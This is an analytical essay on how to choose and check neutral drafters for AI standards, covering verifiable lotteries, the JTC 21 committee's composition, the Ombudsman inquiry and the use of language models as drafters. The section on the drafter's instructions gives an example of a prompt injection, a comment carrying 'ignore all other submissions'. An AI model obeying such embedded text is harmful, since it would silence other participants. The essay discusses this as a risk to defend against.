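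Shortlisting also guarantees each side at least its third choice out of five. The side that picks from the three shortlisted names gets this by choosing the one it likes best, and the side that writes the shortlist can get it by listing its own three favourites. In laboratory experiments, many people misstated their preferences under strike-and-rank, and shortlisting led to better results, broadly as the theory predicts. However, the subjects knew the payoff of each option, while real parties may know little about how a candidate would draft.

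Either method shows that two parties found the drafter acceptable, which is useful evidence of balance between them. It doesn't show whether those who didn't take part would also accept the drafter. For example, small developers and the people whom AI systems affect might object to a drafter on whom large developers and consumer groups agree.

Whoever writes the original list also has a lot of influence. Suppose the candidates are at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on the same ten-point scale of strictness. Developers who want a lax drafter strike 6 and 8, consumer groups who want a strict one strike 2 and 4, and the candidate at 5 remains. If the organiser had offered 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the same procedure would have chosen the candidate at 7. Both sides would have used all their strikes, and an observer who didn't know the candidates would have seen nothing wrong.

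### Random selection that anyone can recompute

A lottery prevents the parties and the organiser from choosing the drafter, provided that it really is random. The IETF, the internet standards body, has needed such a lottery for a long time. Its leaders are chosen by a nominating committee, whose ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers. Donald Eastlake's RFC 3797 (2004) describes how to make the draw so that anyone can check it:

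1. The organiser publishes a numbered list of eligible people and allows time for objections to it.
2. Before the result can be known, she names a public source of random numbers, such as a state lottery on a particular future date.
3. When the numbers come out, she puts them into a fixed format and runs them through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number.
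4. She divides that number by the number of people on the list. The remainder identifies the person chosen.
5. For each further place, she removes the person already chosen, adds a counter to the text and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the list is Adeyemi, Brandt, Costa, Dimitrov and Eriksen, and the lottery number is 42. RFC 3797 uses the MD5 hash function. Its full format adds punctuation and a counter, which this example leaves out. The MD5 hash of the text "42" is a1d0c6e83f027327d8461063f4ac58a6, a number in base 16, where the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15.

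Because 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, a hexadecimal number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of this number add up to 214, so the remainder is 4. Remainders start at 0, so 4 selects the fifth name, and Eriksen becomes the drafter. If the lottery number had been 43, the remainder would have been 0 and Adeyemi would have become the drafter.

Anyone with a computer can repeat the organiser's arithmetic, so nobody has to trust it. She had to publish the list before she knew the number, so she couldn't try different lists until she found one that favoured her friend. A real draw uses several longer numbers, because a two-digit number has only 100 possible values and wouldn't give each candidate exactly the same chance. The numbers also have to come from a source that is hard to influence. A share price is a poor choice if someone with money can move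 its last digit just before the market closes.

The procedure needs strict rules about when a draw can be repeated. If the organiser can find an excuse to run it a second time when she dislikes the first result, her friend's chance of winning rises from 20% to 36%. The IETF had to repeat a draw in 2006 after people complained that the list of volunteers had come out too late and included someone who wasn't eligible. The complaints were reasonable, but so was the worry about second draws. A body that uses this method should decide in advance what to do if a selected person is ineligible. The safest option is to take the next name that the same calculation produces.

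A verified draw proves only that nobody steered the choice from the published list. An organiser can still influence the result by adding names to that list. If one of five candidates has ties to developers and the organiser adds three more who do, the chance of drawing a drafter with such ties rises from one in five to one in two. The IETF limits a related risk by allowing no more than two voting members of its nominating committee to share the same main affiliation. This rule also relies on people declaring their affiliations.

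A lottery gives every candidate an equal chance, but it does not make the winner neutral. If the candidates lean towards strictness levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, their average is 5, but a single draw has a 40% chance of picking one of the two extremes. Drawing three people and letting the majority decide is much safer, because all ten possible groups of three have a middle member at 4, 5 or 6. A lottery therefore suits a small commission better than a single drafter, unless the pool contains only people whom all sides have already accepted.

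### Whether the organiser can cheat

Strike-and-rank lists and lotteries are no use for choosing a drafter if the person who runs them can ignore the rules. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied this problem for auctions in *Credible Auctions* (2020). They call a procedure *credible* if the person running it never gains by breaking the rules in a way that no participant could detect. Participants in a credible procedure don't have to trust the person running it.

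In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the winner cannot check whether the seller is honest. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but the seller, who alone has seen both bids, can tell him that the other bid was 95. If the winner pays his own bid instead, the seller cannot raise the price by lying about the other bid.

A strike-and-rank list has the same weakness when the parties send their answers privately. In the example with five candidates, suppose both sides honestly strike D and E. The organiser prefers C and announces that C has won, although the rules could not have produced that result. The developers know they didn't strike A or B, so they conclude that the consumer groups must have. The consumer groups conclude the same about the developers, so each side has an innocent explanation for the result.

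Publishing both sets of answers after both have arrived removes the organiser's opportunity to abuse the procedure. With shortlisting, the sides don't need an organiser, because one can send its three names directly to the other. A private lottery is the easiest procedure to abuse, because every possible result is plausible. The method in RFC 3797 makes a lottery credible once the list of names, the source of randomness and the rule for repeats are fixed.

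The risk of detection deters cheating only if someone checks for it and getting caught has consequences. Credibility concerns only how the organiser applies the rules, so it offers no protection if she writes biased rules and follows them openly. In Akbarpour and Li's setting, each participant sees only his own dealings with the organiser. Participants who can share what they saw will detect more, which is a reason to be wary of confidentiality rules that stop them.

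### Published comment logs

Unlike the methods above, which concern who drafts, a comment log provides some evidence of what the drafter did. Standards committees already keep these logs. At ISO and CEN, each row of the usual form records who commented, the clause, the type of comment, the proposed change and the committee's response. Publishing the completed form would let outsiders see which requests the drafter accepted and why she refused the others.

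Without a public log, a drafter can falsely tell the supporters of a clause that other participants objected to it, as in the strike-and-rank example, and the supporters cannot check. There was a similar worry about the consultants who sorted comments for the EU code.

A log is easy to misread, though. A drafter who accepts 95 of 200 comments from companies (48%) and 10 of 50 from consumer groups (20%) seems to favour the companies, even if the full figures don't support that.

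| Type of comment | Companies | Consumer groups |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 90 of 150 accepted | 6 of 10 accepted |
| Substantive | 5 of 50 accepted | 4 of 40 accepted |
| All | 95 of 200 accepted | 10 of 50 accepted |

The drafter accepted 60% of the editorial comments and 10% of the substantive ones from both companies and consumer groups. The companies had a higher overall acceptance rate only because a larger share of their comments were corrections of spelling and layout. Equal overall rates could also hide a difference in treatment, if companies got substantive changes while consumer groups got only editorial ones.

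A critic can find distortion without reading the whole log if the original comments are also public. If the drafter has misrepresented 40 out of 400 comments, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 40. The critic could choose the sample with the RFC 3797 method, so that the drafter couldn't accuse them of picking the worst cases.

A drafting log does not show influence from before the first draft, or a phone call that persuaded the drafter to write a clause nobody had requested in writing. Drafters can also give the same empty reason for every refusal. The log is mainly useful for making favouritism riskier and for giving people who lost an argument a reason they can answer. Keeping one takes little extra effort because the committee has already done the work, but it makes participants more careful about what they put in writing, and some negotiation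 may move off the record.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The European Commission argues that translating the law into technical requirements takes industry expertise, so JTC 21's drafters can't all be disinterested. The committee relies instead on a balance of interests among them, though the assessment of that balance depends on who counts the drafters.

In a report that Euronews covered in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members, of whom 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society representatives made up 9% of the members.

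The European Commission gave a very different picture in February 2026. It had no official statistics but cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both claims could be true of the same committee, because a self-employed consultant can be counted as either independent or industry. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 65 of the 143 members as coming from neither companies nor consultancies. If only seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the independent total would have reached 72, just over half, and if all 24 had, it would have reached 62%. The two counts come from different dates and may differ for other reasons, such as who chose to answer the questionnaire. But as in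 IEEE 802.20, whether most members are independent may depend on who pays the consultants.

Outsiders can't find out the JTC 21 experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for them in May 2025, and the Commission replied in August that it held no documents that showed them. On the internal platform where JTC 21 keeps its files, the only affiliation listed for each expert is the national standards body that appointed them. The questionnaire results behind the more reassuring figure are on the same platform, which requires a personal login, so they aren't public either.

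Company employees alone would hold 38% of the seats, more than the one-third limit ANSI sets for safety committees. That comparison is a little harsh because ANSI's limit applies to the people who vote on a standard, and in CEN and CENELEC the national bodies do that. But the experts decide what the national bodies vote on, and a few of them gained more of this power in October 2025, when the supervising boards moved six drafts to a small group.

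Numbers also don't show who leads the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU partly funds this participation. According to the European Commission, average annual EU grants for all standards work, not just AI, include €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of attending still make it hard for such organisations to take part.

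This is better than the 9% figure suggests, and it makes simple domination by large technology companies less likely. But outsiders still can't verify the committee's neutrality, because they can't see whom the public-interest groups in important posts are negotiating with.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It asked for minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations to be published, and for consultants to name their clients. It also asked for rules on balance and conflicts of interest similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

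In January 2025, the Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for the content that standards bodies produce or for how they produce it (European Commission, 2025). The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. In her letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she points out that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and expects the Commission to monitor their development in detail. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

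In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers. It conceded much less on openness and gave three main reasons.

One of the Commission's arguments was that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, so the court's ruling on public access to harmonised standards doesn't cover drafts or minutes. That may be legally correct, but it doesn't help people check a drafter's neutrality, because they need to know who wrote a clause while they can still object to it. By this reasoning, the public gained a right to read EN 18286 when the Commission cited it in October 2026, but no right to learn how its clauses were drafted.

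The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so releasing a nearly final draft might cost them some sales, but nobody would buy a list of the experts' employers instead of the standard. In its January 2025 reply, the Commission had also cited data protection as a reason to withhold participants' names and minutes. That objection is more serious, but a table giving only the number of experts from each type of organisation, with consultants counted under their clients' category, would identify very few people.

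Its remaining argument concerned the rules for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, that rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose much of the expertise it needs. This is a good argument against requiring members to be disinterested when a committee relies on a balance of interests, but it doesn't answer the request for disclosure. IEEE asks participants who sponsors them and then lets them take part, and JTC 21 could do the same without excluding anyone.

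Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, JTC 21's experts must not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Such rules help people speak frankly and explore compromises that their employers haven't approved. They also prevent the members who know most about a drafter's undisclosed client from warning anyone outside the committee.

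In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman praised the Commission's detailed answers and said they had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness, but she considered transparency unresolved. The Court of Justice had ruled that the public interest requires access to finished standards, but it had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She therefore asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

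On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, and the request covered the standards bodies' own practices. The Ombudsman thereby rejected the Commission's argument that the bodies' openness is purely an internal matter for private organisations. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, and the Commission can't simply rewrite the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC. But the Commission has some power over them, because it decides what to request, pays part of the costs and chooses which standards to cite. It already requires a report every six months on how the two bodies have ensured appropriate representation, and it could ask for figures on affiliations in that report and publish those figures.

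Publishing the questionnaire results would take an afternoon, but a change in the law could go further. On 6 October 2026, seven weeks before the Ombudsman's request, the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), its aims include increasing transparency, making certain standards free to access and cutting the average development time from about six years to four. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will come too late for most of the decisions in JTC 21's first standards.

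## Language models as drafters

Several research groups have proposed that a language model, a program that learns to write from large amounts of text, write the common text, while people rank its drafts, criticise them and decide whether to adopt one. This resembles the one-text procedure used at Camp David, with software as the mediator. The researchers mainly wanted to let more people take part in less time, but their work also helps to answer whether a model's neutrality is easier to check than a person's. A model can produce a thousand drafts from the same comments, but a person cannot write the same standard twice without remembering the first attempt, so checks on a human drafter mostly look at her interests or at how she got the job.

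### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. They tested it on UK residents, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round takes about 15 minutes:

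1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group, based on all the opinions.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this until it has four winning statements.
5. The members rank those four themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
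6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The system writes revised statements in the same way, and the members rank them.
7. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks any candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose two members want developers to retest their models every three months, two want every twelve months, and the fifth wants every six. If six months is the other four members' second choice, it beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one member ranks it first. When no candidate beats all the others, the method compares the sizes of the majorities.

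In the follow-up *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that this simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The election also gives the system some of an agenda setter's power, because members see only four of the 64 candidates. If none of the four contains a clause a member wants, she can't vote for it, though she can ask for it in her critique. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) makes the related objection that the Habermas Machine pursues fairness only after a model has written the candidates, and that nothing ensures the model writes them fairly.

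### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary says they also found the statements fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

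The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, but didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the procedure may explain much of the effect.

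A separate trial used 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of nine questions, opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. This could mean that good arguments persuaded people or that the model influenced everyone in the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it. They found a small positive association that could easily be due to chance. This result is only weak evidence that the model had no influence.

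*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gives more reason for caution. It also mostly tested models from Google DeepMind, its authors' employer, but as facilitators of live discussions. In groups of three, 879 people discussed how to divide $7,200 among charities. The models did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they found the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. They also reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the model was steering the result, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a drafter is neutral.

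A model's rewording can also weaken an objection. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model restated junior members' private messages to the whole group. The juniors wrote more but felt less influential and less satisfied, and senior members often discounted what the model had written. The same might happen to a consumer group's only expert on a committee.

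None of these participants had to follow the text they agreed on. A company that expects a testing rule to cost it millions has far more reason than they did to refuse a compromise. A well-worded compromise would not have kept the advertisers in the Do Not Track group.

### Minorities and the voting rule

Where members disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated from the wording that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. The critiques evidently gave minority opinions more weight, although members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

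In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that these are averages. In any particular group, the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. They propose a *proportional veto* instead, under which members who make up 30% of a group could block a text if they all preferred to it more than 70% of the texts the model might write.

Suppose three of ten members publish their models' parameters, and the other seven slightly prefer a standard that bans this. The three object equally to every text with the ban. If the ban appears in 10% of the texts the drafting model tends to write, the three prefer the other 90% and can block any text that contains it. If it appears in 40%, they prefer only 60% and can't. Their protection therefore depends on how often the drafting model includes the ban, which its developer can change. Chooi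 and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the model's range of texts broadly acceptable. They have tested the idea only on preferences that ChatGPT generated.

The choice of voting rule matters as much as the choice of model. If five members' ideal levels of strictness are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 9, majority rule gives 4, while a rule that protects the least satisfied member gives 6. The organiser who chooses between these rules is deciding how strict the standard will be, but she does so openly, and people can debate her choice before the model writes anything.

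### Generative social choice

When opinions conflict, one statement can't represent everybody. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a model write *k* statements for *n* participants, with each statement representing *n*/*k* people. Their guarantee, *balanced justified representation*, means that no group of *n*/*k* or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The other statement can be any that someone could write, including one that nobody has thought of.

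Suppose ten people comment on a testing rule and the summary has room for five statements, each representing two people. Six people want outside tests before every release, two want them only for the riskiest models, and two want none. If only two statements supported testing every release, at least two of the six would be represented by a statement they disagreed with. Two people are enough for a valid complaint, though one person with an unusual view is not. The summary therefore needs three statements for the six and one for each of the other two groups.

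To produce the statements, the model first looks for one that *n*/*k* people would all rate as highly as possible. The procedure assigns the statement to those people, then repeats the search with those who remain.

The proof assumes that the model can predict exactly how any person would rate any statement, and that it always finds the best possible statement. Real models fall short of both. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed people's ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-level scale. It also did poorly at identifying which people could agree with one another, so the researchers used a separate statistical method to group them. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, prove a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. An organiser would still need to know the size of those errors to tell how much of the guarantee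 still holds.

In a trial on abortion policy, the method turned the views of 100 US residents into five statements. Another 100 residents rated these, and 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write five statements, the figure was 78, so the more elaborate method did only slightly better. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used people's own ratings to decide which statement to assign them.

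A standard can't contain five conflicting testing rules, so this method is better suited to summarising comments than to writing the standard. It could have helped with the EU's code of practice, where campaigners worried about the consultants who sorted the submissions. Fish and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't depend on the model, in which participants would vote on each other's statements as well as the model's. If a large enough group preferred a participant's statement to the ones it had been assigned, the organisers would not adopt the model's summary.

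### Tests that only a model allows

Running the same comments through a model many times shows how much of a draft is due to chance. A clause on outside evaluators that appears in 19 of 20 drafts is unlikely to be there by chance, while one that appears in only three could easily have been missing from a single draft. But an organiser can also rerun the model until she gets the draft she wants. If a clause she likes appears in one draft in ten on average, 20 runs give her an 88% chance of getting it at least once.

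To prevent this, she could publish the comments, the instructions and the exact version of the model in advance. She could also take the starting number for the model's random choices from a public lottery, much as the IETF does when selecting its nominating committee. Anyone with the same model and settings could then try to reproduce the draft, which would make the procedure more credible. This works best with a model that outsiders can download, because companies often change or withdraw the models they host.

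A tester can also swap the names on the comments. If the model accepts 60% of a set of requests when they're attributed to developers and 45% when they're attributed to consumer groups, the names are affecting the draft. A difference that size could be luck with 20 requests, but almost certainly not with 400. Swapping names won't reveal a preference for the polished style of a company's lawyers, or for the arguments that companies usually make. Fish and colleagues had a model summarise people's answers before using them, partly to reduce the effect of writing style.

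Finally, models from several developers can each write a draft from the same comments. If only one draft leaves out a duty to report accidents, reviewers can examine that omission. These tests are easy to run, and no human drafter could take them, so a model's neutrality is easier to check in these respects than a person's. However, the tests detect only differences, so they would miss a fault that all the models share.

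### Shared slant

Models do share some faults. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising up to 1,000 opinions. Every model represented people less well if they thought they held a minority view. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs but was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers picked out unusual opinions automatically, the gaps were 0.03 to 0.04, compared with at most 0.002 for randomly chosen opinions. An automatic scorer that agreed only moderately with human raters produced these figures, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

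The Habermas Machine represented minority views better, perhaps because its groups were small and members could object to the first draft. A standards body that uses a model to summarise comments should therefore let the commenters correct the summary.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise. Centrist views should have made up about a third of the summaries but accounted for only 4% to 22%. The three families of models also leaned in different directions. Comparing the models with one another would have revealed these differences but not the shortage of centrist views, which the researchers found only by comparing the summaries with the articles. However, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries can reduce the slant of the news.

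Asking a model for its opinions is a poor substitute for testing its drafts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models gave answers near the center on a political questionnaire, and that telling them to be centrist changed little. But in a test with news articles, larger Gemma 3 models shifted to the right when writing summaries.

All these measurements concern general politics, and a text can be balanced between left and right and still favour AI developers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) places a model's answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing text and a right-wing one. A more useful test for safety standards could adapt this method, with a clause written by developers at one end of the scale and one written by consumer groups at the other. People who understand the subject would still have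 to judge where the draft falls between them.

### Instructions and the developer's interest

The person who writes the model's instructions can slant a draft without changing the model. "Write a rule that developers can follow" and "write a rule that prevents serious accidents" both sound neutral, but they would probably lead to different testing intervals. Publishing the instructions lets everyone check them for slant and try other wordings. Participants can also hide instructions in their comments, such as "ignore all other submissions". Fish and colleagues say their system needs protection against such attacks before anyone uses it for important decisions.

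The developer's conflict of interest is harder to deal with. The most capable models come from companies that an AI safety standard would bind, including the three that plan to set up their own standards body in the United States. A human drafter who worked for one of them would have to declare it. Comparing models from rival companies helps, but the companies may all prefer cheaper tests, and their models may all be biased toward them. This bias could arise without the developer intending it, because a model that has learned to describe its maker's safety practices as responsible might treat them as good enough for everyone.

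The research has similar ties to AI companies. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and also tested it for slant. Moats and Ganguly's *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) reports that OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. The same programme partly funded the work of Fish and colleagues. The Habermas Machine team and Fish and colleagues both published their participants' responses, so outsiders can at least repeat the analysis.

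Small biases in a model's drafts are hard to detect. Suppose a clause that suits developers appears in 55% of one model's drafts and 50% of another's. A tester would need about 1,600 drafts from each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Software makes this feasible, but the tester must first suspect that particular clause. She also needs a comparison model from someone with no stake in the standard, and such models are usually less capable.

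A standards body could reduce the risk by using a model only to summarise comments and propose wordings, and leaving a balanced committee to choose among the wordings and amend the result. The committee would need enough time to read the text closely, which the delegates who dealt with Office Open XML did not have.

### Use by governments and standards bodies

Governments have begun to use language models for parts of this work. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote. They could have amended or rejected the text, but they didn't know to check it for the mistakes that models make.

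In May 2025 the UK government reported that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials. That is encouraging, but the government was assessing its own tool, and matching the main themes doesn't show that Consult preserved unusual objections. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

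No AI safety or evaluation standard is publicly known to have come from a procedure in which a model writes the common text and people rank, criticise and ratify it. Individual experts may already use chatbots to write clauses or comments. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out about this where a committee keeps its working documents private, as JTC 21 does.

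## When a standard deserves acceptance

Councillors in Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters without being told that ChatGPT had written it. They could have liked every clause and still complained about not being told, because their objection would be to the ordinance's legitimacy, not its content. An AI standard also needs legitimacy, both with developers who lost the argument over a clause and with members of the public who have never heard of the committee.

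### Three sources of legitimacy

*Governing in Europe* (1999), by the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. *Input* legitimacy comes from the participation of the people a rule affects, and *output* legitimacy comes from how well the rule serves them. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added *throughput* legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including whether the people running it are competent, open and answerable for their decisions.

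For example, a rule that requires outside tests before a model's release has input legitimacy if small developers and the people affected by models had a say in it. It has throughput legitimacy if the drafters disclosed their clients and answered the comments they received, and output legitimacy if the tests catch dangerous models at a reasonable cost.

Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may tolerate a rule they had no part in making if it clearly works. Good throughput can't replace either, but secrecy or favouritism in the process can discredit both. If she is right, publishing a comment log won't make up for shutting out the people a standard affects, and one hidden client can discredit a standard that works.

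AI safety standards are hard to judge by their results because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%. The chance of five years without one is then 90% with the rule and 82% without it, so five years without an accident is very weak evidence that the rule works. Until there is better evidence, people mostly have to judge a new standard by who took part and how the drafters behaved.

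### What experiments find

In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested what makes the public see an international organisation as legitimate. They ran a survey experiment in four countries in different regions, covering organisations that deal with the economy, security or climate change. They varied whether an organisation seemed democratic, expert and fair, both in its procedures and in its results. All three qualities affected how legitimate people thought the organisation was, both as features of its procedures and as features of its results. More of the qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies.

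The experiment suggests that a standards body shouldn't rely on either expertise or participation alone. But respondents could take the descriptions at face value, while someone judging a real committee hears competing claims about whether it is fair, as with the two counts of who sits on JTC 21.

Procedure also seems to matter less when people have something to lose. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran many experiments, some with hypothetical cases and some in the field. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the decision they wanted mattered far more.

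Those results concern what people say they accept, whereas *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, looked at what people do. Subjects played a game for money in which each player earned more by cheating, although everyone did better if all cooperated. The players voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random. The fine increased cooperation by about 40% more when the players had chosen it than when the computer imposed it. If an imposed fine raised cooperation by 20 percentage points, a chosen one would raise it by 28. The researchers allowed for how people had voted, so the difference wasn't just that cooperative players tend to vote for fines.

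In a field experiment, *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects through either a meeting of representatives or a vote of all villagers. The two ratification rules led to fairly similar projects, but villagers accepted the decision more readily after a direct vote. They were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute.

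Openness has a more limited effect. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues described school decisions to participants and varied how much the public could see. Full openness usually did no better than deciding privately and then giving careful reasons. It did better only when the decision-makers came close to an ideal of reasoned discussion. So a committee that keeps its meetings private could gain a good deal by publishing a proper answer to each objection.

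None of these experiments studied companies, which may follow a rule they think illegitimate because their customers insist, or ignore one they helped write. The experiments also measure whether people accept a decision, not whether they should, and the charity experiment with AI facilitators showed that the two can differ.

### The legal argument

European lawyers have an argument for more accountability that doesn't depend on public opinion:

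1. A rule with legal effects should come from a process that is publicly accountable. The people it affects should be able to read it, find out the reasons for it and challenge it.
2. Harmonised standards have legal effects.
3. Private committees write these standards and offer the public little of that accountability.
4. The committees therefore need safeguards like those that bind public bodies, such as duties to disclose who took part and to give reasons, and review by a court.

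The second premise rests on *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in October 2016. The builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, even though a private body had written it. The EU court said yes, because the standard "forms part of EU law". It noted that the Commission had requested and monitored the standard and published the reference to it, and that products that met the standard had a presumption of conformity.

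The court also held that the presumption did not settle whether the stone was good enough under ordinary Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, a company that follows an AI standard might still lose a contract dispute over a faulty system.

*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (March 2024) supports part of the first premise. Two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell the standards. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, holding that people must be able to read a standard that is part of EU law to know their rights and obligations, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one. The court didn't decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

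Neither ruling establishes that the committees themselves need public-law safeguards. In *James Elliott*, the court treated the standard as EU law partly because the Commission controlled the process, so the committees' defenders can argue that this control already provides the accountability critics want.

Defenders add that the standards are voluntary and that the Commission reviews them before citing them. They are voluntary, but small companies are less able to reject them than large companies are. Suppose a company can meet the AI Act by following a standard for €200,000 or by building its own proof of compliance for €500,000. Rejecting the standard costs an extra €300,000. A large provider can afford that to escape a clause it dislikes, but a start-up may have no real choice.

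Some standards are mandatory. EU tobacco law requires manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the test machines leave open tiny holes in the filter that smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so smokers inhale more than the machines measure. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the law's reference to the ISO standards. It added that the standards could bind companies with access to them, but not the public, because the EU had never published them in the Official Journal. If lawmakers wrote an AI evaluation standard into law this way, it could underestimate a danger just as badly.

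The Commission's review is a better answer than the claim that standards are voluntary, because the Commission answers to Parliament and the courts. It can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it while excluding particular clauses. But it can't rewrite clauses, and it mainly checks whether the text fits the law. A standard can fit the AI Act and still favour one side, for example by requiring the kind of test one company sells.

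The argument therefore justifies disclosure more clearly than it does court review of every clause. Disclosure would require little effort, and the European Ombudsman has already asked for more of it. Court review could delay a standard for years whenever a losing party sued, and a judge is poorly placed to decide whether ten test runs are enough.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

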